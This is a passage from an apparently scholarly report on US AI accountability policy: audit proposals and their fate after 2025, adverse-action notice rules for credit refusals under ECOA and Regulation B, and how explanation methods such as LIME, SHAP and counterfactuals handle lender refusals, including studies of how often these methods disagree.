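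Opponents of mandatory measures included the Chamber of Commerce and Business Roundtable (2023), an association of more than 200 chief executives. Business Roundtable wanted the government to look for gaps in existing law before writing new rules, and it wanted each organisation to choose safeguards that suited its risks. The Chamber had "strong apprehensions" about mandatory third-party audits because the field lacked research, standards and experienced practitioners. It said audits can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which might lead small firms to merge or stay out of the market. But it did want the law to require developers to give deployers detailed instructions.

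In 2023, there was a strong argument that AI auditing was too immature to be made mandatory. The HR Policy Association, which represents employers, pointed out that no accepted standard existed for judging whether a hiring system was biased. Without a standard, an audit may reveal little except the auditor's preferences. Goodman accepted that requiring audits of all high-risk systems might not yet be feasible, but she thought requirements would help the field develop faster. Few people will train as AI auditors while nobody has to hire one, so the profession could take a long time to mature without requirements.

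The Certification Working Group, another commenter, called the costs modest compared with the cost of developing a system. This is plausible for a company training a foundation model, but much less so for a small lender with a simple credit model.

Supporters of mandatory rules wanted to regulate different things. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft concentrated on the most capable models, and OpenAI's licences would have applied only to models likely to surpass those already shown to be safe. The AFL-CIO was concerned with systems that employers use on workers. The three companies' proposals on licensing and pre-release testing would have created no new duties for a bank that refuses a loan.

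### The eight recommendations

Goodman's report made eight recommendations in three groups, including guidance and support. Under guidance, federal agencies would work with others to write guidelines for AI audits and auditors, standardise what companies disclose, and clarify how liability law applies to AI. Under support, the government would pay for staff, data, computing power and tools for independent evaluators, and for research into testing.

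The last group, regulatory requirements, had three parts. Agencies would require independent evaluations of high-risk systems "as needed". The government would build central expertise and perhaps keep national registers of high-risk systems, incidents and audits. It would also require its suppliers, contractors and grant recipients to adopt sound practices for the AI they use in that work.

The report favored some mandatory measures over relying entirely on voluntary best practice. It did not say which systems would need an audit, what would count as failing one, or which agency would decide. An enforceable requirement would need these details, and commenters had disagreed on each of them. None of the eight recommendations would have entitled people to an explanation of decisions about them.

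### After the change of administration

The recommendations depended on agencies and a Congress willing to act on them. Goodman presented them as a natural follow-up to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Congress did not then pass a law requiring independent audits of high-risk AI.

The less coercive proposals did better. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal support for AI evaluation and interpretability research, and acknowledged that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which Goodman had wanted Congress to fund, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on national security. The White House also replaced Biden's rules for federal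 agencies' own use of AI, but still required agencies to test high-impact systems and assess their effects before using them. The surviving proposals were mostly for funding, research and rules for the government itself, which few of the companies had opposed in 2023.

Before writing the plan, the White House held its own consultation, which drew more than 10,000 comments by March 2025. OpenAI, which had supported licensing two years earlier, now proposed a voluntary partnership in which AI companies would work with the federal government and get relief from state AI laws. In December 2025, the administration took up the complaint about state laws in an executive order. Anthropic's position changed less. It still wanted serious testing of advanced models, but it now stressed the government's ability to test them for national security risks, whereas in 2023 it had stressed what developers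 should have to do before release.

The two administrations had also asked different questions. The NTIA asked how to make AI companies accountable, and mentioned audits and licences as possibilities. The Trump White House asked how to sustain American dominance in AI and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. A company seeking influence had reason to answer each administration in its own terms, so OpenAI's two letters do not show what it would have accepted if either had proposed a specific bill.

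## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In 1976, long before anyone published a code of AI principles, Congress required lenders in the United States to give reasons for refusing credit. It added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which it had originally passed to stop lenders from discriminating against women. The Senate committee considered the duty "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the rules under the Act. Lenders who knew they would have to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate. Applicants could use the reasons to improve their credit, or to correct a lender that had relied on wrong information.

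### What a lender must tell the applicant

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the CFPB publishes with an official commentary in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give her its reasons in writing or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender cannot just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or that her score was too low.

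The commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If she passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then turned her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review, not the score.

Regulation B does not specify how many reasons a lender must give, but according to the commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders also need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, a lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant therefore learns which factors mattered, but not necessarily what would have got her approved.

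The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains ten sample forms. The best known, Form C-1, is a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "Limited credit experience" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income", followed by a blank line for any other reason. Form C-3 is a letter for lenders that use credit scoring. It lists reasons why the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants", such as "Type of occupation".

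The checklist appeals to lenders because using these forms properly satisfies their duty to give reasons. But they may not just tick whichever reason comes closest. A lender that considers only bank references, for example, must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score when refusing someone to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The lender must still give its reasons under ECOA, because the key factors explain the score and not the lender's decision. For example, a homeowner with a good credit score might be refused because her house is worth too little, which would not be among the key factors behind her score. The FCRA's notice rules also cover employers, landlords and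 insurers that act on consumer reports.

### How a scorecard produces reasons

A points-based scorecard gives an applicant points for each item of information, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each item with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants. It then gives as reasons the items on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

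Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 170. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average, people who just passed | Her shortfall | Average, all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent credit inquiries | 25 | 43 | 18 | 46 | 21 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 44 | 24 |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 42 | 12 | 60 | 30 |
| Time at current address | 40 | 38 | none | 42 | 2 |
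| Payment record | 55 | 44 | none | 58 | 3 |
| Total | 170 | 202 | | 250 | |

The lender calculates the averages in advance. When it refuses someone, it subtracts her points from the average for each factor, sorts the shortfalls by size and gives the largest few as reasons. If this lender gives two reasons, comparing her with people who barely passed yields recent inquiries and length of credit history, while comparing her with all applicants yields debt and length of credit history. Both letters would be lawful and faithful, since she lost points on every factor named. The comparison with people who barely passed is probably more useful to someone who wants to be approved next time.

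So even a simple scorecard can give two correct answers, but the disagreement is limited because the points are not in doubt. Her recent inquiries earned her 25 points whatever her debts were, and 18 more points on that factor would have raised her total by exactly 18.

### Why the same routine fails for machine learning

A machine-learning model usually doesn't assign separate points to each factor, because the effect of one input depends on the others. For example, a model might estimate a 4 per cent risk of default for most people, including those with only a short credit history or only high debts, but 12 per cent for people with both. If the bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent, it will refuse our applicant, who has both.

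If the bank reruns the model with a typical credit history in place of hers, the risk falls to 4 per cent, so her short history seems to account for the whole difference of eight percentage points. But a rerun with typical debts instead also lowers the risk to 4 per cent, so her debts seem to account for all eight points too. Changing one factor at a time therefore attributes 16 points in total to the two factors, when the difference is only eight. The feature attribution tool SHAP would assign four points to each factor. These add up to eight, but the equal split comes from SHAP's rule for dividing the difference between factors, and other rules are possible.

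Hundreds of inputs make it harder to rank the reasons for a refusal. Suppose 40 of them measure slightly different aspects of how the applicant uses her credit cards, and each accounts for 1 per cent of her shortfall, while the age of her oldest account accounts for 5 per cent. If the lender ranks inputs one by one, the age of the account comes first and card use may not appear in the letter. If it groups related inputs, card use comes first with 40 per cent. Regulation B does not specify how to group inputs, so the lender chooses.

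The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two scorecard comparisons. A lender with an unusual scorecard can use this provision, but a model with no average points per factor has no scorecard results to compare with. A lender using such a model can try a post-hoc explanation tool, but different tools may rank the same applicant's factors differently, and the lender cannot be sure in advance that a regulator or court will accept the result.

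### The Bureau's two circulars

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit "regardless of the technology used", and that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from doing so. It rejected the defence that a model is "too complicated or opaque to understand".

The circular did not ban black-box models, and it allowed lenders to use post-hoc explanations, but the Bureau warned in a footnote that these only approximate the model. Lenders had to be able to validate the approximation, which the Bureau thought might be impossible with less interpretable models. Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022) quotes the Bureau's remark that law-abiding companies had long used advanced methods and had "been able to provide the rationales". Their ability to provide rationales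 is reassuring only if somebody has checked that the rationales were accurate.

FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, an analysis of the 2022 policy, noted that lenders were responsible for the notices even when a third party had supplied the model. The NTIA's commenters disagreed over whether developers or deployers should carry the burden, but credit law had already placed it on deployers.

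The CFPB addressed the sample forms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), which it released in September 2023 and formally published the following April. It said that lenders could not rely on the forms' checklist if the reasons listed were not the real ones, or use a broad reason to obscure a specific one. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, even if the lender believed that her profession mattered because of future income.

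The circular applied the same reasoning to shopping data. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped could probably not give "purchasing history" as the reason, and would likely have to disclose details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought. The example resembled a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of reducing credit for customers who used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

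### What survived the changes of 2025 and 2026

The CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents on 12 May 2025. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), its acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the Bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. He complained that many of the documents went beyond the law, but he did not single out either circular. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but the Bureau's list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, still includes the 2022 circular.

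The withdrawal did not change the duty. The circulars had never been binding, as the 2023 one acknowledged, and much of their content came directly from Regulation B and its commentary, which were not withdrawn. Lenders and consumer groups agree on this but stress different parts. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025) told lenders that such documents "do not carry the weight of law". Diane Thompson of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, said "the law is still the law" and that consumers' lawyers could still use the old guidance's reasoning. *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the law firm Venable's advice to companies, warned that state examiners, plaintiffs and courts may already have adopted some of the withdrawn positions.

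The footnote on validating post-hoc explanations is the part of the circulars most open to legal challenge, because Regulation B never mentions such explanations. A court could still reach the footnote's conclusion from the requirement that reasons "accurately describe" the factors considered. The warning against ticking the closest reason on a form is much less open to challenge, since it appears in Regulation B's appendix of sample forms.

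Enforcement has changed more than the law. Vought announced that the Bureau would cut its enforcement back to what statutes require, and would not prioritize cases against firms that did not follow the withdrawn guidance. But other federal agencies and state attorneys general can also enforce the law, and refused applicants can sue. They have five years to do so, up from two, as the CFPB noted in *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). A lender that sends an inaccurate letter today may therefore have to defend it under a later administration.

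In 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B twice without changing the rules on adverse-action notices, which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists among the parts that remain. The first amendment, issued in April and effective from 21 July, removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Under the second, issued in May, lenders will not have to include their reasons for refusals in the data they report about small-business loans, as the Bureau explains in *12 CFR Part 1002*. Small firms can still find out why they were refused, but regulators and researchers lose a way to compare reasons across lenders.

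The loss of the effects test makes a truthful letter less useful as evidence. If a letter cites a factor that appears neutral but screens out far more black applicants than white ones, an applicant suing under ECOA has to show intentional discrimination under the new rule, or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Act. The woman who wanted to borrow against her home could still bring a claim based on effects under the Fair Housing Act, which covers such loans. Someone refused a car loan would have to rely on state law for such a claim.

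The National Fair Housing Alliance has challenged the April rule in court in Washington, and two other groups sued in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case, so it is not a neutral commentator on the rule.

### Disputes about how to comply

None of the main parties disputes that lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. In January 2025, the CFPB said that "advanced technology" was no exception to the law. Lawyers writing in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) replied that, to their knowledge, nobody in the industry had suggested it was.

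There is disagreement about how specific the reasons must be. Lenders have generally wanted official wording they can use safely. When the Federal Reserve Board, which used to write Regulation B, revised it in 2003, industry commenters opposed most of the major changes but asked for more, or clearer, reasons on the model forms. A longer checklist would help with common reasons, but it could never keep up with the unusual data, such as shopping habits, that some lenders score. Fintech firms often compete by finding such data, so the 2023 circular's demand for detail would have burdened them more than a bank using a conventional scorecard.

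Consumer advocates value specific reasons because applicants can check them. An applicant who is told that shopping at a particular kind of store counted against her can tell whether the lender has confused her with someone else, whereas "purchasing history" is too vague to check. But very detailed reasons may help people game a model or reveal how a vendor built it.

People also disagree about whether regulators should approve explanation methods. An approved list would remove much of the risk that Patrick Hall described, of paying for a technique that a regulator later rejects. But it could also protect a lender that sent out wrong reasons because it used an approved tool on an unsuitable model. The CFPB took a middle course in *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a report on its examinations of lenders that used credit-scoring models, some of them built with AI. According to the Consumer Financial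 Services Law Monitor, the CFPB expected lenders to test and validate their reasons rigorously, and this was its clearest direction yet on how to derive reasons from machine-learning models.

Four months later, the May 2025 withdrawal also removed the Bureau's policies on no-action letters and sandbox approvals, which had let individual firms seek some assurance before launching a product. Lenders therefore faced lighter regulation but lost a possible way to gain certainty about their methods.

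Something like the scorecard arithmetic still works with the interpretable models that Rudin favours. The 2022 circular partly matched her position. It ruled out any model whose reasons a lender could not validate, but it let lenders judge whether their own validation was good enough.

The parties also disagree on whether a reason should be something the applicant can act on. Congress hoped that reasons would help people improve their credit, but Regulation B does not require lenders to give reasons that applicants can change. A lender may cite "length of residence", which improves only with time, or occupation, which few people would change to get a credit card. Counterfactual explanations, like those from Davis and colleagues' software, come closer to what Congress intended.

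A lender could not lawfully send an applicant only the reasons she can act on, because the commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason. If her profession was a principal reason and her card balance a minor one, advice to pay down the card would be practical but would conceal why the lender refused her. A duty to give useful advice would therefore have to supplement the present duty to give the principal reasons. Lenders would then face complaints from people who followed the advice and were refused again, perhaps because the lender had since changed its model.

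### Why this principle became a requirement

Congress could turn the principle into an enforceable duty partly because a credit refusal is easy to identify. The law classes it as an adverse action, a term that also covers closing an account or refusing to raise a credit limit. It specifies who must explain the decision, to whom and by when, most of which the OECD principles leave open. The duty applies to every lender, whatever technology it uses, so Congress did not need to define AI or predict which models would be risky.

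The consequences matter just as much. The applicant can take the letter to a court that has power over the lender, which makes the court a forum in Novelli and colleagues' terms. Lawyers at Troutman recalled private lawsuits over the notices that card issuers sent, or failed to send, after cutting customers' credit limits.

It is harder to prove that a lender's refusal letter gives inaccurate reasons than that the lender never sent one. An applicant who receives four plausible reasons cannot run the lender's model to check whether they were the real ones, and she has little cause to sue unless something looks wrong. A government examiner could test the reasons against the model. The CFPB described this kind of work in January 2025 but has since chosen to do less of it.

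## Explanation methods and whether they agree with each other

US credit law requires lenders to give accurate reasons for a refusal, but lets them choose how to find those reasons. A lender whose model is too complex to interpret directly usually needs a post-hoc explanation tool, most often LIME or SHAP. Both produce feature attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to the decision, but they calculate these differently, so a lender can get different reasons for the same refusal depending on which tool it uses.

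### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complicated model near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). To explain why a lender's model refused an applicant, LIME makes up applicants who resemble her and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, giving more weight to the applicants most like her. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. They estimate how much the lender's model's output would change if one of her inputs changed a little.

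LIME generates these applicants at random, so running it twice can produce two different explanations, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes. The user also has to decide how closely the generated applicants should resemble the real one.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the inputs are the players. They divide the gap between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a reference case, which is often the average prediction. The share of input i is

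φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where:

- n is the number of inputs, and S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group;
- v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference values;
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is therefore the change in output from switching input i to her value as well;
- the fraction is a weight, equal to the share of all possible switching orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i;
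- Σ adds up the results for every possible group S.

An input's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output from switching that input from the reference case's value to the applicant's, taken over every order in which the inputs could be switched. The values add up to the full gap between the two cases' outputs. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out that LIME does not guarantee this. Lundberg and Lee proved that, within a broad class of attribution methods, only one solution has this property and certain other desirable ones.

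Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because each extra input doubles the number of groups. Seven inputs make 128 groups, and 30 make more than a billion, so SHAP software usually approximates. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version for models built from decision trees instead uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values, quickly enough to explain card payments as they happen.

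### One refusal with two main reasons

The Shapley formula does not specify the reference case, and the choice of reference case can change the explanation even for a model simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a lender calculates a score as 600 + 2 × income (in thousands) − 3 × debt ratio (in per cent), and approves anyone who reaches 600. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt ratio of 40 scores 600 + 60 − 120 = 540, so the lender refuses her.

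| She is compared with | Their income | Their debt ratio | Their score | Contribution of her income | Contribution of her debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 50 | 35 | 595 | −40 | −15 |
| Someone just approved | 35 | 20 | 610 | −10 | −60 |

Her income is 20 thousand below the average applicant's, and each thousand is worth two points, so it contributes −40. Her debt ratio is five percentage points above the average, and each percentage point subtracts three points, so it contributes −15. Low income is the main reason for the refusal in this comparison. Compared with someone the lender only just approved, she loses 10 points for income and 60 for debt, so debt becomes the main reason. The contributions add up exactly in both rows, and both explanations are faithful to the model.

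LIME would fit a simple model to this formula and recover its two slopes, 2 and −3, without comparing her with anyone. The slopes measure how sensitive the score is to each input, but they depend on the units. If the lender recorded income in hundreds, the slope for income would fall to 0.2, though the lender's scoring model would be the same.

A counterfactual explanation doesn't require choosing a reference case. If only one input changes, she reaches 600 by doubling her income to 60 or halving her debt ratio to 20. An income of 36 with a debt ratio of 24 would also work, so there are many correct counterfactuals and someone has to pick one. The two inputs are also linked, because the ratio measures debt against income. If her debt payments stayed the same, an income of about 42.4 would be enough, because it would also lower the ratio to about 28.3.

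Regulation B allows lenders to compare an applicant with all applicants or with people who barely passed, so it does not settle which reason the lender should give. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a reference case close to the approval threshold, because the letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused someone instead of approving her. The example supports this argument, because the average applicant scores 595 and would also be refused. Our applicant could therefore match the average and still not get a loan.

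Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure for writing refusal letters that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later sought to patent. It groups related inputs, calculates Shapley values against an approved reference case, and names the groups with the largest values. The procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but the Wells Fargo researchers' example used someone at a favourable 75th percentile on every input.

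The procedure can also leave out a reason worth checking. In one of Shanklin and colleagues' examples, a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to credit history and card use, so a letter listing the top two reasons cites late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either item in the letter. If that figure was an error in her credit file, the letter would not prompt her to check it.

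Ranking inputs by how much changing each one alone would change the output does not solve the problem. If a model applies a penalty when either of two conditions is met, and both are met, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither.

### How often the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first detailed study of how often explanation methods conflict in practice. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees said methods disagreed if they picked different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input counted for or against the outcome. They did not object to different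 numbers alone, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One interviewee had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal in which one counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and the other counted it against.

The researchers turned these criteria into six measures and applied them to six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients, the rates at which a model's output changes with each input. The data included news articles, photographs, records of 1,000 German loan applicants, and records of 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

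Disagreement was common but varied widely. It was greater for the German loan data, which has 20 inputs, than for COMPAS, which has seven. It was as great or greater for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simple type of model. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement), while two of the gradient methods had a correlation of almost zero.

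In some of these disagreements, neither method is wrong. They give different answers because they measure different things, as in the loan example. But a lender that has to name four reasons still needs to know which answer to use.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations of the same COMPAS prediction. In 68 per cent of answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which they would rely on, they often chose a method because of its theory or because it was newer, or the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because an accurate explanation of a model's strange behaviour will look wrong to someone who expects the model to behave sensibly.

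The study's most quoted figure is that 86 per cent of practitioners settled disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to settle them. That was 12 of the 14 participants who said they encountered such disagreements at work. The other two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but it shows that experienced users lacked a shared procedure.

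More recent interviews suggest that this has not changed much. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews, held between December 2023 and September 2024, with 15 people who worked on explaining systems that process text, such as software that matches CVs to jobs. About two thirds worked in industry and the rest in academia. SHAP was the most common method, with eight users, followed by LIME with seven. Eleven considered the methods they used insufficient for their purposes. Several said they had no benchmark for comparing explanations, and seven treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable. The 15 were volunteers from 94 people the researchers contacted, so they may have had stronger opinions than most.

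Most borrowers repay, so credit data contain few defaults to learn from. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that LIME and SHAP explanations of credit models become less stable as this imbalance grows. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the two methods on artificial data and finds SHAP more stable. A stable explanation can still be wrong, but a lender can hardly write a letter explaining its decision to an applicant if the explanation changes when nothing about the applicant has changed.

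*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed changing how models are trained, rather than changing the explanation methods, so that the methods agree more. The developer can control how much they agree. This could spare a lender from choosing between conflicting reasons, but agreement between two methods does not prove that either is right.

### A test on credit models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such tools work for refusal letters. Stanford's business school and FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, ran the study jointly, with funding from Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures. The team trained credit card models on real credit records from 2009 to 2017. The simplest was a logistic regression with just over 40 inputs, and the most complex was a neural network with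 several hundred. The team then treated 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above 10 per cent as refused.

Five companies that sell explanation tools each named four reasons for every refusal, and the researchers did the same with four free versions of LIME and SHAP. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers devised two indirect tests.

In the look-alike test, they found another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four reasons. If the model would approve the look-alike, something other than those four reasons must have mattered. In the change test, they changed the four inputs, usually in the applicant's favour, and counted how many refusals became approvals. A good set of reasons should produce few approved look-alikes and many approvals after the changes. The table gives the averages.

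| How the four reasons were chosen | Complex models: look-alikes approved | Complex models: approved after changes | Logistic regression: look-alikes approved | Logistic regression: approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions to the refusal | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On complex models, the SHAP tools in the table did far better than random choice, while LIME did only slightly better than random. On the logistic regression, LIME was much closer to SHAP and beat it in the change test. This makes sense because LIME approximates the model's behaviour with a straight line, which fits a simple model better.

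The gap between SHAP and LIME may be partly due to how the tools ranked inputs. Two of the three LIME entries ranked them by the absolute size of their effect, which can select inputs that counted strongly in the applicant's favour. SHAP entries that ranked inputs this way also did worse on complex models. A lender could therefore buy a good tool and still give applicants poor reasons because of one setting.

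Even the best tool turned only 15 per cent of refusals by complex models into approvals. When a model has hundreds of inputs, four of them rarely decide the outcome. The companies also had to find a realistic way for each applicant to gain approval within a year, but for complex models they often suggested too many changes or impractically large ones.

Tools that did well in these tests tended to name the same inputs, and much of the remaining disagreement disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs. For example, one tool might cite payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, but both would count as late payments. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the project, therefore recommends careful grouping. Grouping also loses information. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*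 (2026) notes that a group for card borrowing does not show whether the applicant's balance was too high or her credit limit too low.

The credit bureau had disguised some of the inputs, so the team could not test the final step of turning them into words an applicant would read. The team also did not test models that are readable by design. Still, the study shows that lenders can compare explanation tools without knowing the true reasons for a decision, so they have little excuse for choosing one by reputation.

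### What counts as faithful

Shanklin and colleagues compared three published measures of faithfulness and proved that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

One of the measures, sufficiency, is whether the model would reach the same result using only the inputs named in the explanation. Another, comprehensiveness, is whether the result would change without those inputs. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy or a missed mortgage payment, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy passes the sufficiency test, because the bankruptcy alone is enough for a refusal. It fails the comprehensiveness test, because the bank would still have refused her over the missed payment.

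Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims. The letter is right if it claims that the bankruptcy was enough for a refusal, but wrong if it implies that she would otherwise have got the loan. Regulation B requires reasons that accurately describe the factors considered, but it doesn't specify which of these claims a letter makes.

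### Readable models or later explanations

Rudin would avoid this problem by using readable models. She argues that if a separate explanation matched a black box in every case, it could replace the black box, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. A lender that uses a separate explanation also has to check both the model and the explanation, since either could be mistaken.

This objection is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which can make a narrow claim that is exactly true. For example, the statement that an applicant would have been approved with a debt ratio of 20 is not an approximation, though it leaves out most of what the model does.

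Rudin also argues that black boxes are often no more accurate than interpretable models when the inputs are meaningful and well organised. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, which predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues' results offer some incidental support. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression and a neural network were both 84 per cent accurate. On the German loan data, logistic regression was 74 per cent accurate and the neural network 70 per cent, but the test set had only 200 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

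Larger comparisons are less favourable to her. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* summarises a decade of credit-scoring benchmarks in which combinations of decision trees beat logistic regression by a margin that was "material but not overwhelming". A more accurate readable model might close some of the gap. Any remaining gap matters because, according to FinRegLab, machine learning could help lenders assess millions of people with little conventional credit history, who are disproportionately black, Hispanic or on low incomes.

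Defenders of post-hoc methods say lenders can have both accuracy and explanations. *Unlocking the Black Box* (2025) argues that SHAP and LIME can make complex credit models as explainable as simple ones. Blattner and colleagues' results partly support this claim for SHAP but count against it for LIME, which did little better than chance on complex models in the look-alike test. Zest AI (2025), which sells credit models, also argues against a move to "interpretable" models. It says its own technique differs from the "problematic" post-hoc ones and that an experiment confirmed the technique's accuracy. The company ran that experiment itself and would lose business if regulators adopted Rudin's view.

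Some lenders take a middle course by restricting the model in advance, for example so that a higher debt ratio can never improve a score, and then using a post-hoc tool to explain the restricted model.

### When the explainer has something to hide

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) shifted the debate from accuracy to incentives in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. An engineer who uses SHAP to find a fault in her own model wants the right answer, but a lender explaining a refusal to someone who might sue has a stake in what the answer is, and also chooses the method, settings and reference case. They argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for legal transparency in such conditions, because there is usually no single true explanation to check the given one against.

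In the loan example, a lender that did not want to give low income as the reason could compare the applicant with someone just approved and cite her debt ratio instead, without misstating any number. Shanklin and colleagues likewise warn that providers can select explanations that are hard to contest.

A lender could also deceive these tools deliberately. LIME and most versions of SHAP query a model with artificial applicants, whose combinations of inputs are often unlike any real person's. A dishonest lender could build a system that recognises these applicants and sends them to a harmless model, while a discriminatory model scores the real ones. The tool would then accurately explain the harmless model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that this weakness cannot be removed from tools that have access only to a model's inputs and outputs. It recommends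 using readable models or audits that inspect the model itself, and argues that a post-hoc explanation showing no discrimination does not prove a model is fair.

That argument means that an explanation from an interested party is weak evidence unless someone else can test the model. An applicant has only the lender's letter, but a supervisor who can test the model could look for discrimination directly and might not need the explanation. The argument does not apply to tools with access to the model's internal structure, such as the version of SHAP for decision trees, and it does not show that lenders commonly cheat.

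### What the standards settle

Standards bodies could limit a lender's choice of explanation method by naming one or setting a pass mark. Three of the main documents on explainability do neither for systems such as credit models.

Three of NIST's four principles of explainable AI, by Phillips and colleagues, together call for a system to give understandable and faithful reasons for its output. Under the fourth, knowledge limits, a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output. For example, a credit model built on data about salaried workers should flag a self-employed applicant instead of scoring her as usual. The document describes LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, but it does not require any of them or specify how accurate an explanation must be.

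ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) is a technical specification, a type of document that the two main international standards organisations publish on subjects that are still developing. It sets out what different groups want from explanations and describes approaches that could meet those needs. Developers can use it to choose a method, but two developers who follow it equally carefully could choose different ones.

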